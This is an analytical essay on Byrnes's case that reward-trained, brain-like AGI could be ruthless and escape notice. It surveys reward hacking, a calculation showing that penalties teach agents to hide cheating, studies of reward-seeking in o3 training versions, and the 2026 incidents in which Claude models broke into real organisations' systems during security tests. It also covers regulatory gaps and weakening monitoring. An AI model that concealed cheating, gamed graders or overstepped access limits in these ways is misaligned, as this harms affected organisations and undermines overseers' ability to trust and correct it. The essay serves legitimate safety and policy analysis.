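An LLM asked to avoid losing at Tetris would know that pausing forever isn't what the user meant. After ChatGPT appeared, many researchers came to regard the idea of an AI that takes instructions too literally as almost a joke. Byrnes expects the problem to return with brain-like AGI, because programmers will have to write its reward function in code, and its desires will form around what the code rewards, whatever the programmers meant.

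An obvious remedy is to have people rate the AI's behaviour, train a network to reproduce their ratings, and use that network as the reward. Developers already do this with LLMs, but they often add a penalty for straying from the pretrained model:

score = predicted rating − β × distance from the pretrained model

The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty for departing from pretrained behaviour. If developers train hard without the penalty, the LLM finds outputs that the rating network wrongly scores highly, such as the word "bean" over and over. That makes the LLM useless but does no damage. A brain-like AGI would have no pretrained behaviour to stay close to, and Byrnes thinks that training it as gently as an LLM would leave it "writhing around". Training it hard enough to make it capable would also make it good at finding the rating network's mistakes.

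Ratings have a further weakness, since people can punish only the cheating they notice. Suppose an agent earns 10 points for finishing a task and loses 100 if its overseers catch it cheating. Honest work finishes the task 40% of the time, cheating always does, and the overseers catch 5% of cheats:

honest work = 0.4 × 10 = 4

cheating = 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 5

If the overseers catch 10% of cheating, the expected reward for cheating is zero, and the agent does better by being honest. But if the agent learns to hide its cheating and lowers the risk of being caught to 2%, the expected reward rises to 8, so a reward meant to discourage cheating teaches the agent to conceal it.

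An AI that never stops learning would at least keep receiving corrections. After a mistake, the reward function would lower the AI's estimate of similar plans. But the correction would come too late if the AI had already copied itself to outside computers or rewritten its own reward function. Constant learning also makes the AI harder to supervise. If it has spent six months building up a company, a weaker AI that checks one of its decisions may have to go through most of what it learned in those months to tell whether the decision was sensible.

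### Whether developers could make it kind

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of doom at around 5%, argues in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023) that human values form by principles not very different from those of deep learning. He says brains and leading AI systems both learn a model of their environment mainly by prediction, and use a relatively small amount of reinforcement learning to direct it. Pope thinks the developers of LLMs, who weren't trying to copy the brain, arrived at a similar method because few methods work.

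If that is right, the next advance will probably be compatible with today's safety techniques. Pope lists eleven research ideas that sounded alarming, such as letting networks edit their own weights, and says that most didn't work very well. The ones that did tended to work with existing ways of aligning models. Greenblatt, replying to *Foom & Doom 2*, similarly expects that training on human feedback and methods for looking inside networks would carry over to a system like MuZero, and that its developers would probably include an LLM in it.

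Byrnes agrees with Pope that the brain learns from both prediction and reward. But an LLM's prediction of a person's next word is also its action, while a brain that predicts what somebody will say still has to choose what to do, and Byrnes thinks reward ultimately shapes that choice. Pope's comparison shows that brains and LLMs have similar ingredients, but it doesn't address this difference, which is what matters for whether an AI that learns to predict kind behavior would also be kind. Greenblatt's suggestion answers Byrnes better, because a system built partly from an LLM could start with some of the LLM's habits. It is unclear whether those habits would survive years of learning from reward.

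Pope also rejects a popular argument from evolution. According to this argument, evolution "trained" people to want food like gazelle meat, but they ended up wanting ice cream, and an AI's training will fail in the same way. Pope replies that evolution shaped people's values only indirectly, by building a learning process that rewards sugar and fat. Modern people come to like ice cream because eating it gives them that reward. The lesson he draws for developers is "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions". He adds that this isn't easy. One reason, as the calculation about cheating shows, is that a developer rewards every bad action that goes unnoticed.

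Byrnes is more hopeful than Yudkowsky, partly because he also thinks the comparison with evolution is misleading. Programmers will write an AGI's basic drives, and they can study humans, most of whom care about others and want to fit in. He guesses that human genes build these traits into the brain's reward system with the equivalent of dozens to hundreds of lines of code, which he is trying to identify. He thinks this code must respond to a person's thoughts as well as their actions, which would make it harder to earn the reward by pretending.

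Psychopaths learn about the world much as others do, but lack some of the social drives most people have. Byrnes cites reports that well-meaning attempts to teach them empathy mostly made them better at faking it. On this evidence, a brain-like learning algorithm wouldn't make an AI ruthless by itself, and much would depend on the drives that came with it. But an AI with the algorithm and a crude reward could earn its makers a lot of money, so they might build it long before anyone had worked out the social drives.

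A commenter doubted that kind motives would last even if developers managed to install them, because an AI that disliked killing might avoid doing it personally but still build a successor without that dislike. An AI that wanted people to stay alive would give its successor the same wish. Byrnes answered that people seem to have a sense of responsibility that covers such cases, since someone who builds a robot to murder a friend is still a bad friend. He wasn't sure the idea would apply to a machine.

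### Reward in today's systems

Byrnes doesn't conclude that developers should stick to LLMs. If LLMs keep getting their abilities from imitation, he expects them to stall and something else to replace them. He thinks developers could take LLMs far beyond human knowledge only by making them much better at pursuing results by any means, which would bring back the ruthlessness. Either way, the dangerous AI would be a reward learner, possibly one developed from LLMs.

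One of Byrnes's readers objected that a system built on imitation might keep human-like goals as it improved, since people invented science with their social instincts intact. Byrnes replied that an AI making discoveries alone for centuries would have to keep the ideas that worked and drop the rest, until hardly any of pretraining's influence was left. He may be right about centuries, but his reply leaves open how far a model could get before losing that influence. Claude's part in the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, released in November 2026, suggests it could get a long way, though it isn't clear how much of that ability came from imitation and how much from reward.

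There is now some direct evidence that reinforcement learning leads models to seek high scores from whatever grades their work. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in its reinforcement learning. In one test, they asked a late version for a random odd number, next to a stray note implying that the automatic grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

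For a more systematic measure, they trained two copies of each version on invented articles and textbooks. The first copy read that graders reward one style of code while users prefer another, and the second copy read the reverse. They then compared how often each copy used the first style, A:

gap = rate of A when the grader wants A − rate of A when the user wants A

If the copies used style A 70% and 30% of the time, the gap would be 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both would have a gap of zero. The gap tended to grow during reinforcement learning, while gaps between other authorities, such as users and company leaders, stayed small. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed for its task. Late in training, whether it kept the promise depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded.

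These versions had received no safety training, so the results don't show how the released o3 behaved. But they fit Byrnes's prediction about the direction of change. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow because every leading laboratory is using more reinforcement learning.

### The incidents of 2026

The most serious evidence comes from accidents. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during security tests. Nine days earlier, OpenAI had reported that several of its own models had broken out of an isolated test environment. By September, Anthropic had found a fourth incident and published an assessment of all four. In these tests, the models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error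 had connected them. The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate case with Claude Mythos 5 from its own testing.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, since the models appeared to think everything they attacked was part of a simulation. It later decided it had trusted the models' accounts too much. In its September assessment, Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned in two ways. The models interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them carry on, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning, and they recklessly kept pursuing the task even when this could do harm. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal anything, no cooperation between models and no goal beyond the task.

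The models' behaviour differed considerably. Mythos 5 worried Anthropic most. When researchers replayed the incident with stronger hints that the systems were real, it acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. An internal research model stopped its attack after identifying the target as real, although in most replays it continued. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company and treated it as within the exercise's scope. An early version of Opus 4.6 repeatedly tried to abandon the task.

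The finding about concealment applies to the models' behavior during the incidents. In later questioning, Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer. Anthropic was also investigating its own products, though it has given METR wide access for an independent inquiry.

It is unclear how much reinforcement learning was to blame. Anthropic found mild forms of the biased reasoning in roughly 2–4% of training episodes, but they didn't become more common during training, and the company could not identify a single cause. It suspects that flawed training tasks that reward cheating made the models more likely to cross boundaries. A version of Opus 4.8 that researchers deliberately trained on such tasks carried out a simulated attack on an outside company in 38% of runs, while none of Anthropic's ordinary models ever did.

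Other kinds of reward improved the behaviour. Some training tasks are impossible by design and reward the model for accepting that it can't finish. Anthropic left early versions of these out of Mythos 5's final training, partly because it feared they made the model lazy, and now considers that a mistake. A version trained with more of them averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, against 4.1 for Mythos 5. In a simulation of the incidents, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The newer models still did so often, but the results count against the simplest form of Byrnes's worry, in which more reinforcement learning always means more ruthlessness, because the effect also depends on what is rewarded.

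### A learner with no human text

Every model in these studies learned from human text first, so none of the results directly measures what a system without that pretraining would do. Nor can they be treated as a mild version of what it would do, because pretraining contributes to some of the misbehaviour. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment* describes an Anthropic experiment in which a model learned to cheat on programming tasks and, at the same time, began to sabotage research and cooperate with bad actors. When the researchers framed cheating as acceptable during training, the model still cheated but the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The most likely reason is that the model had learned from human writing that people who cheat tend to be bad in other ways. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that the failures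 of leading models include helping with fraud and coaching whistleblowers, which people also do.

A system that had never read any human text would lack these associations, so it might cheat at programming without turning against anyone. But it would also lack whatever made the research model stop when it found that its target was real. If breaking into a company earned more reward than leaving it alone, learning that the company was real would not by itself give the system a reason to stop.

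The incidents make it harder to believe that an AI with a task will respect other people's boundaries unless somebody gives it a bad motive. These models were first trained on human text and then trained to behave well, and some of them still overstepped those boundaries. This gives us reason to expect worse from a capable AI that learns from rewards and has had neither kind of training, though it doesn't tell us how much worse. To find out, researchers could train similar agents with the same rewards and different amounts of human text, then compare how they treat people who get in their way. The full comparison would need an agent that had become competent in the world without any human text, and nobody yet knows how to build one.

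## Whether anyone would see it coming

If somebody built such an agent, today's precautions might not catch it. Governments and companies designed those precautions around LLMs, which take enormous computing power to train, come from a few rich companies, and stay the same while people test them. Overseers can also read the reasoning an LLM writes, but only because current models happen to work that way, and the UK AI Security Institute has reported that this kind of monitoring is getting weaker.

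### Thresholds that a small team would never reach

Laws on the most powerful models identify them mainly by training compute. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and so to pose systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. Its developer must notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report incidents and protect the model from attackers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives 10²³ FLOP as a rough threshold for counting a model as general-purpose.

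The American thresholds are higher. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to "frontier models" that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, including any later reinforcement learning. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same figure and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

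Suppose a team of five people owns four RTX 4090 gaming cards. In a year of 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, the cards could perform at most

4 × 8.3 × 10¹³ × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 10²² FLOP

At that rate, the team would need nearly 10,000 years to reach the American threshold. Ten H100 data-centre chips, each running at about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, would be much faster but still far too slow.

| Threshold | FLOP | Byrnes's estimate as a share of it | Time on ten H100s |
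|---|---|---|---|
| EU guide to general-purpose models | 10²³ | 1/5 | 4 months |
| EU presumption of systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 1/500 | 32 years |
| California and New York | 10²⁶ | 1/5,000 | 317 years |

Byrnes's estimate of 2 × 10²² FLOP would have to be 500 times too low for the system to reach the EU's main threshold, and 5,000 times too low for it to reach the American ones.

The American laws also have a revenue test. Most of their duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue the year before, including the duties to publish a safety framework and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from internal use. Investment isn't revenue, so a start-up that had raised a billion dollars and sold nothing would be exempt from those duties, however large its models were.

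The wording may also exclude some kinds of AI. Both states define the models they cover as "trained on a broad data set", but David Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, wants to build a system that learns from its own experience without human data. A developer could argue that such experience isn't a data set, though a court might disagree.

EU law is more flexible. The Commission, acting on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, can designate a model as a systemic risk because of what it can do. A model below 10²³ FLOP can also count as general-purpose if it is general enough. The Act could therefore cover a highly capable system if the five-person team sold it in Europe.

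The larger gap in the EU is that the Act doesn't cover research, development and prototyping before release, as the European Commission's *Scope and objectives* confirms. The legal text, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also exempts systems that exist solely for scientific research, although the pre-release exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions. An AI that escaped from the laboratory during development might do so before most of the Act's duties applied to it.

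The Commission would also have to find out that the system existed. According to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), the Commission gained the power to demand access to leading models on 2 August 2026, when its evaluation unit had 36 staff. If 20,000 groups could build a dangerous system, each staff member would have more than 500 groups to watch.

Legislators foresaw part of the problem. The European Commission can change its thresholds as algorithms improve, and its *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the 10²⁵ figure as under review. California's legislators acknowledged in their law that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks, and they required a yearly review of the law's definitions. But that review is meant to keep the law aimed at frontier models and "well-resourced" developers, which is nearly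 the opposite of the focus needed to catch a small team with cheap hardware.

Lower thresholds would also cover harmless work. A limit of 2 × 10²² FLOP would apply to anyone who could spend about $13,000 on computing at 2025 prices, including many university groups. New York's law exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges, regardless of how much computing it uses.

### Testing a system that keeps learning

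Even if a developer volunteered a new kind of AI for testing, the results might not stay valid for long. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual sequence for LLMs as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Freezing stops the weights from changing, so testers examine the same model that people will use, and the results hold until the developer releases a new version.

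The essay describes a hypothetical coding assistant, CodeBot, that updates its weights whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Before release, testers confirm that it refuses to write malicious software. Users then object to its refusals. Suppose 990 out of every 1,000 who object have a legitimate reason, such as testing their own company's security. If CodeBot learns from what satisfies users, it learns that giving way works 99% of the time, and it may end up giving way to the other ten as well. The test report would then no longer describe how CodeBot behaves, even though nobody had attacked it.

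CodeBot could also learn how to exploit security flaws from conversations with honest researchers. New learning might overwrite its safety training, because both are stored in the same weights. Frequent retesting would help, but CodeBot would learn from the tests too, and it might come to recognise them and behave more cautiously only while being tested.

Byrnes raises a related problem in *Foom & Doom 1*. An AI that keeps learning might fail to understand something during testing but work it out later. If experts try hard to get a frozen model to help design a biological weapon and it can't, that is useful evidence about the model people will use. But if a system that learns as well as a person fails the same test, the result shows only what it can do at that point.

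The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests that regulators could require new tests whenever a system drifts too far from the version that passed, or monitor it continuously. It also suggests that developers could log what the system learns and keep its safety behaviour in a separate part that changes less. If researchers had identified 50 internal features that produce refusals, they could check those features after every batch of updates.

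None of these methods is fully developed. Limiting drift also suits a coding assistant better than an AI valued mainly because it can master any job, since that AI has to change a great deal to be useful. There may still be time to improve the methods, because the weights of the leading public models normally stay fixed during use.

### Why Byrnes expects little warning

Outside testers can examine a system only if its developers let them. Byrnes doubts that anyone would release the new kind of AI before it became superintelligent, or even use it much internally. Training would be so cheap that its developers wouldn't need early customers to pay for it. Engineers could spend a month making the system much better instead of preparing the current version for sale. The developers might also delay a release over safety concerns, or because they thought a brain-like AI might be conscious.

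Byrnes expects tens of thousands of possible builders, who would also be hard to watch. He thinks ten H100s would be nearly impossible to track, so governments would gain little by monitoring every giant data centre. He also sees no realistic way to regulate people who experiment with small models and publish the results. As a precedent, he cites an algorithm that spread despite US export restrictions, which the courts found unconstitutional.

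The figure of tens of thousands applies only once the method is public. Before that, perhaps only one group would know it. If that group kept the method secret, rivals couldn't copy it, but most outsiders couldn't study the danger either. Byrnes thinks a group with excellent secrecy and a long lead could use the time for careful tests, but that this would realistically slow things down by months at best.

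Byrnes also worries about campaigns against AI. Most focus on LLMs, so a researcher who wants to replace LLMs with something more powerful can present that work as part of the solution. Byrnes says nearly everyone he can think of who does this research describes it in terms that suggest safety, such as "controllability" or "robustness". He believes they are mostly sincere, and expects them to convince regulators as well as themselves.

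This is a real risk for campaigners, but how serious it is depends on which replacement they support. Bengio's Scientist AI is also an alternative to today's agents, and supporting it might make a takeover less likely. Campaigners also have a practical reason to talk about LLMs. Byrnes imagines them replying that people warned about AI in general for decades and hardly anyone listened until the warnings were about systems the public could see.

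### How much computing the alternatives use

Byrnes's scenario would be hard to detect mainly because he expects the new method to be cheap, but the best-known companies trying to replace LLMs are spending as if it will be expensive. Ineffable Intelligence raised $1.1 billion at a $5 billion valuation in April 2026 (Kahn 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*), and LeCun's AMI Labs raised nearly as much.

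Google Cloud (2026) announced in June that Ineffable would use one of its largest clusters of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, and said that learning from experience requires "enormous computational scale". An LLM's developers can collect existing text, but a system that learns from experience has to generate its own data, as AlphaZero did. Computers must therefore run the learner, and often a simulated world, as well as adjust the weights.

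World models seem to benefit from scale too, judging by the *RoboJEPA* experiments.

Google Cloud sells computing, so its announcement is partly an advertisement. A laboratory may also rent a large cluster to run many small experiments, so the cluster's size doesn't measure how much computing any one system needs. Byrnes could add that neither company has found the brain's learning algorithm, so their methods are a poor guide to how much computing it needs. Still, the best-funded attempts to replace LLMs are large, public projects that suppliers and investors know about.

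An AI project could be easy to notice and still not be covered by the law. *RoboJEPA* needed 10²² FLOP for handling objects, a tenth of the EU's lowest compute threshold. Even with 10,000 H100s, a company would need about four months of continuous training to reach the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, so it could do a lot of serious work below it.

A discovery by a small group might also reach a large company before it became dangerous. If the first version were 1,000 times less efficient than a brain, as Greenblatt thinks it might be, training it could take 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 63 years on ten H100s. A company with 100,000 of them could do it in just over two days. Greenblatt notes that the data centres built for LLMs might still be available.

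On those assumptions, the company with the most spare computing power would probably be the first to exploit a published discovery. Regulators would at least know where to find that company, and it might already have outside evaluators. But if researchers made the method efficient while it still looked unimpressive, as Byrnes expects, the company would lose much of its advantage.

### Precautions that would still work

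Incident reporting is one precaution that doesn't depend on how a system learns or how much it costs to train. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, and New York allows 72 hours. Both require a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The incidents include two that could happen with any kind of AI: a loss of control that injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely.

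California requires frontier developers to report incidents only if they involve models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, though it encourages them to report incidents with smaller models too. Legislators could extend the reporting requirement to any AI that escapes its developer's control, without applying the rest of the law to every small laboratory.

Whistleblower protection could matter even more if five people are working in secret, because the only warning may come from one of them. SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents, so it wouldn't cover anyone on a small team below the compute threshold. California's general whistleblower law would still apply, but it may offer less help to someone who reports a danger that breaks no law.

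Better computer security would also help, whatever the AI's architecture, because it would leave an escaped AI fewer machines to take over. But Byrnes points out that a world with no easy opportunities left for people or a mediocre AI could still have many for a superintelligence. Security is therefore most useful against an AI that is dangerous but not yet far beyond human ability.

Byrnes advises preparing before the new method looks important, by working on alignment and on secure ways to test such a system. He doesn't expect the new AI to do this work for us. He thinks that by the time it could contribute to alignment research, it could very easily invent superintelligence, which would be the simpler task. If the next kind of AI is brain-like, though, researchers can already learn something about it by studying brains.

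### Signs of a new paradigm

Byrnes lists several ways a new method could be impressive, such as helping with AI research or creating large commercial opportunities. LLMs already do both, so higher test scores and success at longer tasks would not by themselves show that a new paradigm was approaching. How a system acquired its abilities would be better evidence.

| Sign of a new paradigm | Ordinary progress |
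|---|---|
| A system matches a leading LLM after a thousandth of the training compute | Efficiency improves about threefold a year, so a thousandfold gain takes more than six years |
| A system learns language or a profession without first training on human text | Developers pretrain a model on human text, then use reinforcement learning |
| A system gains deep new skills for months while in use, without help from its developers | A system improves through its notes, or when developers release a new version |
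| A theory of the cortex leads to a program that can do useful intellectual work | Theories conflict, and simulations remain toys |

Each sign could mislead. For example, a small model can look efficient because it learned from a larger model's answers, so a fair comparison has to include the computing used for the larger one.

The earliest evidence would probably come from small experiments. A new method might do worse than an LLM at every size tested but improve much faster as researchers added computing power. They would dismiss it if they looked only at the scores and not at how fast the scores improved.

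People's behaviour could be another clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission, and concluded that the United States was working on a bomb. A research group that suddenly stopped publishing, or a large company that moved much of its computing from LLMs to an unexplained project, would deserve similar attention. Silence is weaker evidence in AI, though, because companies often keep ordinary improvements secret for commercial reasons.

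These signs would be more useful the longer they appeared before superintelligence. The gradual improvement Greenblatt expects would give people time to notice them, while the sharp takeoff Byrnes expects would leave at most two years and possibly only days.
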